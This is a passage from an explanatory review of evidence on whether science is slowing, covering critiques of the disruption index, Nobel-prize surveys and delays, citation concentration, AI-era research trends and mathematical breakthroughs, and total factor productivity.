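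Park's team was not free to share its records from Web of Science, a commercial database, so Holst's team used about 40 million papers from SciSciNet, an open one. Of the papers there with a perfect score of 1, 97% had no recorded references, as did 78% of the patents with that score in Patents View, the source both teams used for patents. Holst's team then checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. The share of works with no recorded references also fell over the decades, along nearly the same curve as the disruption score. Holst's team concluded that the 2023 graphs "trace how metadata quality has increased over time".

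Both sides then ran nearly the same regression. It predicts a work's score from its year, its field, the length of its reference list and a few other things, and Holst's team added a marker for works with no recorded references. These are the falls it gives:

| Works | Period | Fall without the marker | Fall with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in SciSciNet, Holst and colleagues | 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
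| Papers in Web of Science, Park and colleagues | 1945–2010 | – | 0.08 |
| Patents, Holst and colleagues | 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Patents, Park and colleagues | 1980–2010 | – | 0.16 |

The two teams agree almost exactly on patents, where more than half of the original decline disappears. They differ by a factor of two on papers, where the critics' version removes about three-quarters of the original decline. "The decline persists" and "the decline mostly goes away" are therefore both fair descriptions of much the same numbers.

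Park and colleagues stress that the remaining falls are highly statistically significant, and correctly note that their critics never mentioned this about their own table. But with more than 20 million papers, the uncertainty in each year's estimate is about 0.002, so even a trivial trend would be statistically significant. The size of the fall is what matters. Park and colleagues compare it with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), a benchmark repeated in INSEAD's account of the published reply. The corrected fall of 0.08 is nearly as big. For patents, the corrected fall slightly exceeds the gap between an average patent and 37 landmark ones.

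This looks enormous partly because the scores bunch so tightly that moving a median paper up by 0.08, on a scale two points wide, lifts it to the 93rd percentile. Nobel-winning papers are also older on average than the rest of a fast-growing literature, and older papers score higher, so age may explain some of their lead. They also compared percentiles instead of raw scores. Using SciSciNet and leaving out papers with no recorded references, they found that the average paper's disruption score fell 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Over the same period, the shift towards citing older work was 13.2 points and the rise in women's share of research teams was 13.6. It is hard to dismiss the fall in disruption as noise while accepting the other two changes, though percentiles magnify small differences when scores bunch near zero.

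Park and colleagues object most sharply to SciSciNet, where 23.1% of works score exactly 1, against 4.3% in Web of Science. Humanities papers, whose references often sit in footnotes that databases miss, are among the worst recorded, and nearly 70% show no references. The 2023 study had left the humanities out. INSEAD adds that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research but material such as editorials, obituaries, book reviews and even children's books. Park and colleagues also searched Web of Science for the critics' 100 sampled papers and found 48, of which 45 had their references in place. The 2023 study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article.

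The 93% figure describes errors in SciSciNet and does not show that Web of Science has them to the same degree. The patent figure is harder to dismiss because both teams took their patents from the same source, although Park and colleagues also object to how their critics handled patents.

The two sides also disagree about whether to include works with no references in the calculation. Park and colleagues kept them on purpose, because an original invention may have nothing to cite. They name founding patents of biotechnology that cite no earlier patent, including one by César Milstein and Georges Köhler on monoclonal antibodies. Holst's team replies that recent studies usually treat the score of such works as undefined. A few celebrated patents do not show that the other 142,000 or so with a perfect score are pioneering, and 98 of the 100 that the critics checked did contain references. The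 finding that the number of highly disruptive works has held steady also seems less certain, because any count of the highest scores includes these records with missing references.

The dispute over the random networks is more technical. To make one, a computer repeatedly takes two citations, say A citing B and C citing D, and swaps them so that A cites D and C cites B. Enough swaps make who cites whom random, but each work keeps its year and its number of references and citations. Holst's team found that the average score falls almost exactly as it does in the real network. Park and colleagues answer that this is expected, because the shuffling leaves R nearly unchanged. They prefer to compare each paper with its own shuffled versions, or to use the version of the index without R, which falls in the real network and stays flat in the shuffled one.

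The shuffled score stays near 1 in every year because random citations almost never form the triangles that the index counts. Any fall in the real network would therefore stand out, whatever its cause. Their defence also involves a concession, because if the average falls even when citations are random, a good part of the headline decline comes from the growth of the citation network.

The argument continued after publication. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst's team says it has since reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science and that the critique holds there too. Funk says they did the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check because the database is closed. Curry and Waltman, who do not take a side, think open data would have made the dispute much easier to resolve, and report that Waltman's centre at Leiden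 University is giving up Web of Science partly for this reason. Holst has since posted a further reply online. His co-author Vincent Ginis, quoted by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), says the correction means only that the 2023 paper is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, not that it is becoming more so.

### Longer reference lists

Suppose every database were perfect. Petersen and colleagues argue that the average score would still fall, because reference lists keep getting longer. Their argument starts by dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F + B, the number of works that cite the paper:

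CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R / (F + B)]

The first bracket always lies between −1 and +1, while the second has no upper limit. In the worked example, the first is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and the second is 1 + 12 ÷ 8 = 2.5, so the index is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2, as before.

Citation inflation raises R faster than F + B. A later paper can cite the original paper only once, so F + B grows roughly with the number of papers. R grows with the number of papers multiplied by the length of their reference lists, because each extra reference is another chance to cite one of the original paper's references. The ratio R / (F + B) therefore grows in proportion to the length of reference lists. The growth of the average list from 9 entries to 23 would raise the ratio in the example from 1.5 to 3.8 and lower the score from 0.2 to 0.1.

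In real data the ratio is far above 1 in nearly every year, so the score should be almost inversely proportional to the length of reference lists. The lists grew about fourfold from 1945 to 2012, the period Petersen's team studied, which would cut the average score by about three-quarters if the first bracket stayed constant. That would account for most of the reported 90% drop, and the lost reference lists could account for some of the rest.

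A single popular reference can have the same effect. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) illustrates this with two papers that are identical except for the citation rate of one reference. The paper scores 0.69 if that reference is cited at the rate of the 1980s and 0.45 if it is cited at the rate of the 2000s. Even in *Nature*, which has published about the same number of papers each year since the 1960s, references per article rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

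Petersen's team also simulated citation networks. Each run starts with 30 papers that cite nothing and covers 150 years, with the number of new papers growing as fast as it does in reality. Each new paper cites an existing one, with recent and already popular papers more likely to be chosen, and then copies some entries from that paper's reference list. This repeats until the new paper's own list is full. The simulated papers have no content, so they have no originality that could decline.

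When every reference list has 25 entries, the average score rises slowly. When lists start at 5 entries and grow as fast as real ones do, the score falls about as far and as fast as in the 2023 study. In another set of runs, the lists stop growing at 25 entries in year 92, and the score then starts to rise slowly. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journals could cap reference lists for this reason, though that seems a drastic way to fix an index.

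The simulations show that longer reference lists could produce the whole trend without any change in the originality of research, but they do not rule out a real decline.

To correct for list length, Park, Leahey and Funk tried in 2023 subtracting the number of a paper's references from R. Petersen's team objects that this barely helps, because R grows with the number of papers times the length of their lists, and subtracting one list's worth leaves nearly all of that growth in place. The regressions in the *Nature* exchange include the number of references, but they assume that each extra reference lowers the score by the same amount. According to the rearranged formula, an extra reference should lower the score a lot when the list is short and only a little when it is long. A linear regression therefore misses some of the effect and may attribute it to time instead. Accounting for the curve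 could shrink the corrected fall of 0.08 further, but nobody has settled by how much.

Dropping R does not solve the problem either. When a paper has a longer reference list, later papers that cite it have more chances to also cite something on that list, which moves them from F to B. If a paper and a later work that cites it each have 9 references, there are 81 possible matches between the two lists, and if each has 23, there are 529. In the simulations, the version without R also falls, though more slowly.

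To test the idea on real papers, the 2025 study compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* between 2011 and 2015 with articles in PNAS Plus, the journal's online-only format for longer papers. The two formats differ mainly in length, and the study reports that the comparison supports its account. It then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 with at least ten references each. The trend amounted to 0.00045 points over the period, with a slight rise after 2005.

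Park and his colleagues object that most of the decline happened before 1990, so a study beginning in 1995 would miss it. They also suspect that leaving out papers with short reference lists removes the most disruptive ones. The first objection is sound, but it also means that the index gives little support to the view that science slowed down recently.

The same problem affects studies of causes. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans found that large teams develop existing ideas while small teams disrupt. But teams and reference lists have both grown, and papers by larger teams have longer lists. Once Petersen and colleagues controlled for list length, the relationship between team size and disruption became very small and changed sign for teams of eight or more.

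### Patents and missing citations

A gap in the patent data may explain much of the early fall. The 2023 study used digital records of US patents starting in 1976. A patent granted in 1978 would mostly have cited patents from the 1960s and early 1970s, which those records leave out. It therefore appears to have few or no references, and its score is close to 1. By 2000, the records include most of the patents that a new patent would cite.

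The regression figures fit this explanation. Before the correction for works with no recorded references, the average patent's score fell by 0.37 between 1980 and 2010, and 0.25 of that came in the first ten years. After the correction, the score fell by only 0.07 between 1980 and 1990.

The 2024 published version of *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) restores references to patents from before 1976 and adds patent applications. It covers 5.3 million US patents from 1976 to 2016. Newig and colleagues conclude from it that the missing references explain the largest share of the decline, while Park and his colleagues summarise it as a decline that persists "though more modestly". These readings are compatible. The number of highly disruptive patents also rose again after 2008, especially in information technology.

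Missing citations also distort comparisons between countries. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows that the usual practice of counting only citations recorded by the US patent office introduces systematic errors into countries' scores. An inventor in Germany or Japan is likely to have cited, and been cited by, patents filed at home.

### What a high score means

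Even a correctly calculated score may not measure disruption. Newig and colleagues describe four ways an ordinary paper could score highly. Authors can relabel an old idea, and if the new label catches on, later papers cite the relabelled version instead of the original. Newig's team found more than 4,900 papers that promise a "fresh look" in the title, abstract or keywords. Social science accounted for 27% of them but only 8% of the database. Famous papers can also collect courtesy citations from people who do not otherwise use that literature. Authors who neglect to cite relevant earlier work will look more original than careful ones, particularly if their readers copy the omission. And a good review article may score highly because later authors cite it in place of the studies it summarises, even though it consolidates past work instead of breaking with it.

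Newig and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and suggest tests, such as comparing the scores of meta-analyses with the average, but they did not run them. Wu, Wang and Evans had reported that reviews score as consolidating, but they identified reviews by the words "annual" and "review" in journal titles, so they missed the many reviews in ordinary journals. All four mechanisms would raise the index, but they would explain a decline only if the papers they affect had become rarer, and there is no evidence of that. The mechanisms could help explain why social science scores higher than physics or biology. Another likely reason is that social scientists cite many books, which the databases often leave out.

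Newig's team also doubts that disruption is a good measure of progress. Most philosophers and historians of science describe progress as largely cumulative. Newton's mechanics survives within relativity as a special case, and one study of 761 major discoveries, including Nobel-winning work, found that virtually all of them built on earlier knowledge. If they are right, a low average score would be normal for a healthy science. Park, Leahey and Funk say elsewhere that science needs a balance of disruptive and consolidating work, but nobody has worked out what the right balance would be.

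Comparisons of the index with expert judgement give mixed results. The average Nobel-winning paper scores higher than the average paper, but a literature review by Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann found the Nobel evidence inconclusive overall. In biology and medicine, papers that experts marked as containing a new finding or an original hypothesis scored lower, if anything. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) responds to a recent claim that the index can capture the paradigm shifts described by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. The paper calls the concept of disruption vague and the country rankings based on the index implausible.

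One problem with the disruption index is that authors cite for many reasons, including politeness, persuasion and habit, and only some citations show that a paper drew on the work it cites. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that the index becomes noisier as the share of other citations grows. Averaging over millions of papers removes random noise, but it does not remove the effect of citation habits that change slowly over decades.

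In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) propose two tests for every version of the index. It should pick out, from a large pool of candidates, the papers that independent evidence shows to be highly disruptive, and it should do so better than a plain citation count. They also check whether scores depend on irrelevant factors, such as the length of the reference list, and whether the scores separate reviews from original research. Several widely used versions have substantial limitations. The second test is especially useful because an index that cannot beat a citation count adds complexity without identifying disruptive papers any better.

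### The inventory of 105 studies

Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote the 2023 paper, often reply to criticism of any single dataset by pointing to the number of other studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 of them, and Park, Leahey and Funk are among the five people who compiled the list. The group gathered the 1,587 works that cite any of four well-known papers on the index, two of them by members of the group, and kept those with evidence on trends over time. The large majority of the 105 report a decline.

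INSEAD overstates the evidence by describing these as more than 100 independent studies. The inventory lists Microsoft Academic Graph as the data source for 20 of the 105, OpenAlex for 9 and SciSciNet for 7. OpenAlex and SciSciNet both took much of their data from Microsoft Academic Graph, so a fault in its early records would reappear in all 36. Most of the studies also calculate the same index or a close variant. Some do not measure a trend. One found that large teams tend to build on existing ideas, and the inventory counts it as evidence of a decline because teams have grown. The inventory also includes the critiques by Holst and Petersen, on the grounds that a decline appears in their data before, or even after, they correct for the faults they describe.

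Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues of 114 million papers published between 1950 and 2024. It finds a decline in three databases, including Web of Science, after checks for citation inflation and works with no references. Funk and a co-author also compared seven mathematically distinct versions of the index on physics papers from 1893 to 2019, and six of them fell. These results make it unlikely that missing reference lists explain the whole decline. They do less to rule out longer reference lists as a cause, because longer lists affect most versions of the index to some extent.

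The inventory gives most weight to studies that use no citations. Bowen and colleagues analysed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, which supports the 2023 finding quite directly. But another text-based measure of patents, also in the inventory, rises and falls with the economy, while the citation index falls steadily.

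Other entries concern business competition. James Bessen found that the chance of a rival displacing a leading firm is now less than half what it was in the late 1990s. That is an important change, but it began around 2000, after most of the fall in papers' disruption scores, and large firms can become harder to displace for reasons unrelated to science.

Studies of mobile phones, cars, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints replace citations with measures of similarity, and all find that disruption fell over time. These studies may share a different weakness. The first items in any collection have no predecessors in it, so they tend to look original, while later items have more and more to resemble. The study of phones found that each company's first product lines scored highest. An inventory entry on American court cases reports that the average fell from 0.807 to 0.003 between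 1800 and 2000. Some of that fall would be expected, because a young legal system has few precedents of its own to cite. The same boundary effect applies to the early patents with missing references.

Among the exceptions, scores have risen in fetal surgery since 1975, and economics papers that use machine learning became more disruptive than other economics papers after 2010. The inventory argues that an arithmetic error would lower scores everywhere, so rises in particular fields suggest that the index responds to something real. This is reasonable, but errors can also vary by field, because reference lists and record-keeping differ between disciplines and a young field has little earlier work to cite.

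Artificial intelligence research is the most encouraging case for the index. Tang and colleagues followed 646,100 papers and found that their average percentile rank on the index fell steadily from 1950 to 2014, then began to rise. Deep learning was displacing older methods at that time, and the field was no longer young.

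## Expert rankings, prizes and solved problems

The disruption index estimates a discovery's importance from the reference lists of other papers. A more direct approach is to ask scientists who know the field, as Collison and Nielsen did for their 2018 *Atlantic* article.

### A tournament of Nobel discoveries

Collison and Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. A physicist might choose between the discovery of the neutron and that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 people from top-ranked departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade it was made, not the decade of the prize (Nanopolitan, 2018).

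A decade's score is the chance that a discovery from that decade is preferred to one from another decade. If physicists compared discoveries from the 1920s with others 300 times and preferred the 1920s in 195 cases (invented figures), that decade would score 65%. Every win for one decade is a loss for another, so the scores average about 50% whether science improves or declines. The scores can therefore rank the decades but cannot show all of them improving. A score of 65% also doesn't show whether the winning discoveries were slightly or vastly more important.

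The first decade did badly in physics, partly because the Nobel committee was still working out what the prize was for and awarded one for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. The 1910s to the 1930s, the years of quantum mechanics, did best. UnHerd (2018) describes another good spell in the 1960s, then a decline. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century did better than the first, with no clear trend within it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the results as roughly level in all three fields, which is fair for chemistry and medicine but leaves out the decline in physics.

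A level score is still surprising, because the number of scientists grew enormously while the number of prizes did not, and the best of a larger pool should be better. If the importance of discoveries followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 would be 3.9. If a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, which seems closer to the truth, the gain from a larger pool would be much greater. So either the typical discovery has become less important or most of the additional scientists never had a realistic chance of winning a prize.

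The small number of discoveries in the survey limits it more than the small number of respondents, which is the usual complaint. There are only about ten physics prizes in a decade, so the score of the 1920s depends on a handful of results in quantum mechanics. The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*, an angry blog post, reports that the survey approached about 1,000 physicists and gave each respondent 20 pairs. About a quarter of the pairs went unjudged, it reports, because the respondent did not know one or both discoveries. Each of the survey's nine decades still appears in about 300 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points if the answers are independent.

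The skipped pairs could matter more. If physicists have forgotten the minor discoveries of the 1910s, they skip the pairs that include them, and the decade is judged mostly on its famous work. Every physicist also learns quantum mechanics as a student and knows a century of its consequences, whereas there had been only about thirty years for the importance of a 1985 discovery to become clear. Both effects favour older work, although they would presumably also apply to chemistry and medicine, where the older decades did not win.

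Collison and Nielsen suggest that science may have stayed too long in established fields, but a survey of Nobel Prizes is poorly suited to testing this. Alfred Nobel chose the categories in 1895, and there is no prize for computer science or climate science, so new fields hardly enter the comparison.

### The wait for a prize

The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because the committee had mostly been honouring work from the 1970s and 1980s. Collison and Nielsen wrote that only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize, and took this as a bad sign for physics. Their count looks too low. Bose–Einstein condensates (1995), neutrino oscillations (1998), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015) had all won by 2018, though five is still few for 28 years of prizes.

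Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured how the wait between discovery and prize has changed:

| Field | Prize within 10 years, before 1940 | Prize within 10 years, after 1985 | Wait of over 20 years, before 1940 | Wait of over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

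They fitted an exponential curve to the delays, which grow by about 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% in the other two fields. At those rates the wait doubles in about 58 years in physics and 87 years in the other two. Santo Fortunato, one of the team, has since put the average at more than 30 years, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Individual waits vary a lot, and a chart in Scientific American shows them running from 1 to 49 years in chemistry, with an average of 21 over the prize's history.

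The team leans towards the explanation that important discoveries in physics are becoming rarer, so the committee has to reach further back. A backlog could also explain the growing delay between discovery and prize. If physicists made three prizeworthy discoveries every two years and the committee honoured one a year in the order they were made, a discovery from year 60 would wait 30 years for its prize, and one from year 80 would wait 40. The delay would keep growing even though the pace of discovery never changed, and it would grow faster if discoveries became more frequent.

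Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues reject the backlog explanation because the discoveries of graphene and the accelerating universe won prizes quickly. But if the committee let the most spectacular results jump the queue, a backlog would produce both the quick prizes and the long average wait. The researchers also argue that if breakthroughs were as frequent as ever, recent decades should contain at least as many advances on the scale of high-temperature superconductivity as earlier ones, and they do not see that many. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about physics, and the prize delays provide little evidence for it.

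### Turnover among leading papers

Prizes cover very few discoveries. Johan Chu and James Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) instead examines how often new papers replace those that dominate each field. It covers about 90 million papers, as an immunologist notes in a response, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*.

In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans took the 50 most-cited papers in a field each year and counted how many were still in the top 50 a year later. The larger the field, the more of them stayed. Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, while the share of the bottom half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

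Chu and Evans also calculated the chance that a new paper would ever enter the most-cited 0.1% of its field, even for a single year. In a field of 100,000 papers, the top 0.1% is 100 papers. If 10,000 new papers are published, the top 0.1% grows to 110, and the new papers' proportional share is ten places. New papers had a better than 0.1% chance in small fields, where they displaced older papers, but a worse than 0.1% chance in the largest fields. The calculation includes only papers published by 2000, so that each had more than a decade to reach the top 0.1%.

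Their explanation is that readers have limited time. When too many papers appear, people fall back on the famous ones, and authors who depart from those risk having no audience. Narayanan and Kapoor find this persuasive and think that publishing faster may be slowing science. They also cite work by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues on biomedicine, where researchers increasingly experiment on molecules that the field already considers important. But the evidence also fits another explanation. Fields mostly grow as they get older, so the same pattern would appear if the biggest discoveries in each field came early.

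A paper can also stay among the most cited because it describes a useful method. The most-cited paper of all, from 1951, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it when they use the method, whether or not biology is advancing. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026) reports that the share of papers devoted to methods rose from roughly 20% to 40% between 1980 and 2019, based on a classifier that sorted more than 3 million papers. If methods papers also fill more of the most-cited list, the list should turn over more slowly, because a laboratory has little reason to drop a method that works. Physics Today's *It's all too much* rejects this explanation for physics, on the grounds that the top papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. That evidence comes from one journal, and biology may well be different.

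### Counting distinct concepts

Staša Milojević counted the concepts in paper titles instead of using citations. Her program cuts a title wherever it meets punctuation or a common non-technical word, and keeps at most the last three words of each piece. The 1951 title "Protein measurement with the Folin phenol reagent" yields "protein measurement" and "Folin phenol reagent". The program reads random titles from one year until it has collected 10,000 such phrases, then counts how many are different.

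This count uses a sample of the same size every year, so it avoids the flaw in the word counts that Park, Leahey and Funk used to support the disruption index. In Milojević's data, the number of different phrases rose through most of the 20th century, though unevenly from 1935 to 1975. The rise then gradually slowed and stopped in the early 2000s, after which the number fell slightly.

A flat count means that topics are no more varied in a sample of a given size. Science could still find new topics overall, because the literature that the sample comes from kept growing. Nicolas Carayol and two co-authors counted the keywords that authors attached to their own papers between 1999 and 2013. The number of different keywords kept rising, but more slowly than the number of papers. So new topics continued to appear during the years when Milojević's measure stalled, but there were fewer of them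 per paper. Either count can miss a new idea described with an old term, or count an old idea twice because someone renamed it.

### Older scientists and older ideas

Since the mid-1950s, the share of scientific citations that go to papers less than five years old has fallen sharply, mainly because reference lists have grown and most of the added entries are old. There is a similar trend in patents, where academic incentives don't apply. According to a database built by Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi, American patents that cite research cited about four papers from the previous five years around 2000, and fewer than three and a half by 2015.

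One explanation is that scientists are older. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and Evans tested it in *Science* in May 2026, using data on 12.5 million researchers who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that as their careers go on, researchers become better at combining work from fields that nobody had connected, but their papers score lower on disruption. Their references also get older, by about one month for every year of their career.

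This effect is small. After thirty years, a scientist's references are on average two and a half years older than at the start, which hardly fits Evans's remark that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas". If the average age of a whole field rose by five years, this effect alone would make its references five months older on average. The researchers' larger claim is that the effect of ageing compounds in groups, because senior scientists steer their teams and the authors they review towards familiar work. They support this with a natural experiment. In 1994, American universities lost the right to force professors to retire at 70, and the ageing of American science then sped up.

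They also report that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States or Japan. This evidence is weaker, because gaps in citation records distort comparisons between countries. Their finding about individuals is also subject to the faults of the index, and it could arise partly because senior scientists work in larger teams and write papers with longer reference lists.

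### Crowding in computer science

Artificial intelligence is a useful test because it has had several obvious breakthroughs in a short time. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. Evans co-authored both this paper and the study by Hao and colleagues on AI narrowing science's focus, so much of the evidence on concentration comes from one connected group of researchers.

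They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the field's attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all uses. It stayed near 0.26 for decades, then climbed to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Inequality in citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

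Slow growth in the number of papers would not produce such a sudden break. Language models may have contributed to the later part of the rise by making abstracts sound alike, but they cannot explain why it began in 2017.

Some of the other figures are less dramatic than they seem. Of about 919,000 occasions when an author changed subfield, 54% ended in AI, but AI is the largest of only three subfields in the study (the others are systems and theory). At most 46% of the moves were out of AI, so its net gain was at least 70,000 moves, which is substantial but not overwhelming. Reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. However, the conferences listed for the years before 2021 are all editions of ICLR, so part of the fall may come from adding other conferences.

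Lu and colleagues then treat every noun as an idea. An idea counts as alive once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of living ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer. Each time, it later fell below the ceiling that a standard S-shaped growth curve predicted, and the second fall was steeper. They interpret this as a sign that breakthroughs use up the variety that the next breakthrough will need. They see the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

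The stock already seems to be bending downward again in the era of large language models, though the period is too short to be sure. The data may also be incomplete, because they come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, before databases had recorded many of that year's papers. Missing papers push nouns below the threshold of ten.

Concentration is compatible with fast progress, at least for a while. Tang and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and a method that replaces its rivals will naturally attract most researchers. Later progress could suffer, though, because deep learning itself grew out of work that most of the field had dismissed for decades, and fewer people may now be pursuing such unpopular ideas. Nobody can yet tell from these data whether this has harmed the field.

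### Famous open problems

Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, and one measure of progress is how many are later solved. David Hilbert presented 23 in 1900, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven. This measure doesn't depend on votes or citations, because the problems are set in advance and a proof is either right or wrong.

The Riemann hypothesis, which was on both lists, dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the positions of the prime numbers, and states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single vertical line. This implies that the primes are spread about as regularly as they could be. For example, the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by no more than about 1.1 million. A proof produced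 with AI settled the question in November 2026, after 167 years.

It was the most famous of many results that year. Several of the Clay problems were still open in late November, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But OpenAI had published partial results on two of the others, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, Yam News reported that month. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches also raised the record "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searchers used a technique from 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

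AI scores have risen even faster on problem sets written to test AI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Each benchmark problem's author already knows the answer, so solving it shows what AI can do but adds nothing to mathematics.

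Solutions to famous problems are much better evidence. Generations of very able people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no change in publishing habits could produce a proof. Its solution also counts against the idea that the hard problems left over from earlier centuries are out of reach. In the quarter century before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture.

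These counts are too small to give a growth rate, though. They also don't measure the effort behind each proof, and AI companies pick famous problems because solving them makes news. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by Terence Tao and others. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that the push to use such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

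A list of solved problems can miss important progress. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in general, but the "ideal numbers" he invented in the attempt became a foundation of modern algebra. That work would have earned no credit on a list of solved problems until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about astronomy. Models with the Earth at the centre predicted the positions of the planets about as accurately as the model that replaced them, so the change would barely have shown up on a list of prediction problems. Astronomers switched because the new model explained the motions far more simply.

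A proof is also unusually easy to check, and a computer can do much of the checking. A biologist with a promising drug target still needs experiments and then years of trials, however quickly they found it. Most sciences have no agreed list of problems, partly because their best questions can only be asked after a discovery. Geologists in the 19th century, for example, could not have listed plate tectonics as an open problem.

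## Total factor productivity

Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) to try to capture in one number the engineering, management, and trial and error that turn a discovery into cheaper goods. No list of open problems could cover all of that work. People who argue that technological progress has slowed in rich countries usually cite TFP as evidence.

### Growth accounting

Robert Solow gave the method its modern form in 1957. An economist takes the growth in output and subtracts the growth in capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income:

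TFP growth = output growth − *s* × capital growth − (1 − *s*) × labour growth

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3.5% and hours worked by 1%, and *s* is 0.35. Capital accounts for 0.35 × 3.5, or about 1.2 points of the growth, and labour for 0.65 × 1, or 0.65 points. The remaining growth, about 1.1 points, is TFP growth.

The weights are based on the assumption that firms minimise their costs. They buy machines and hire workers until the last dollar spent on either adds the same output, so each input's share of costs shows how strongly output responds to it. Firms with a lot of market power complicate this. The result is also sensitive to the weights, so with a capital share of 0.45, the example gives 0.9% instead of 1.1%.

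Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose only about 30%, and he attributed seven-eighths of the gain to technology in a broad sense. That result is why economists use TFP to study technology.

The official American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The Bureau weights hours by the pay of workers of different ages, sexes and levels of education, so a better-educated workforce counts as more labour rather than better technology. It also weights 90 types of capital by what each would cost to rent. One of them is research and development, which contributed 0.7 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital in 2024. TFP therefore largely excludes a firm's return on its own research, as it does the return on its buildings, and the benefits of research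 that it still includes are mostly those that spill over to others.

### The American record

Growth in output per hour is the sum of three things: more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and TFP. These are official figures for American business outside farming, in per cent a year:

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | From capital | From skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
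| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | – | – |

TFP explains all of the slowdown after 1973, since capital per hour contributed slightly more than before. TFP explains about two-thirds of the slowdown after 2005, and weaker investment explains most of the rest.

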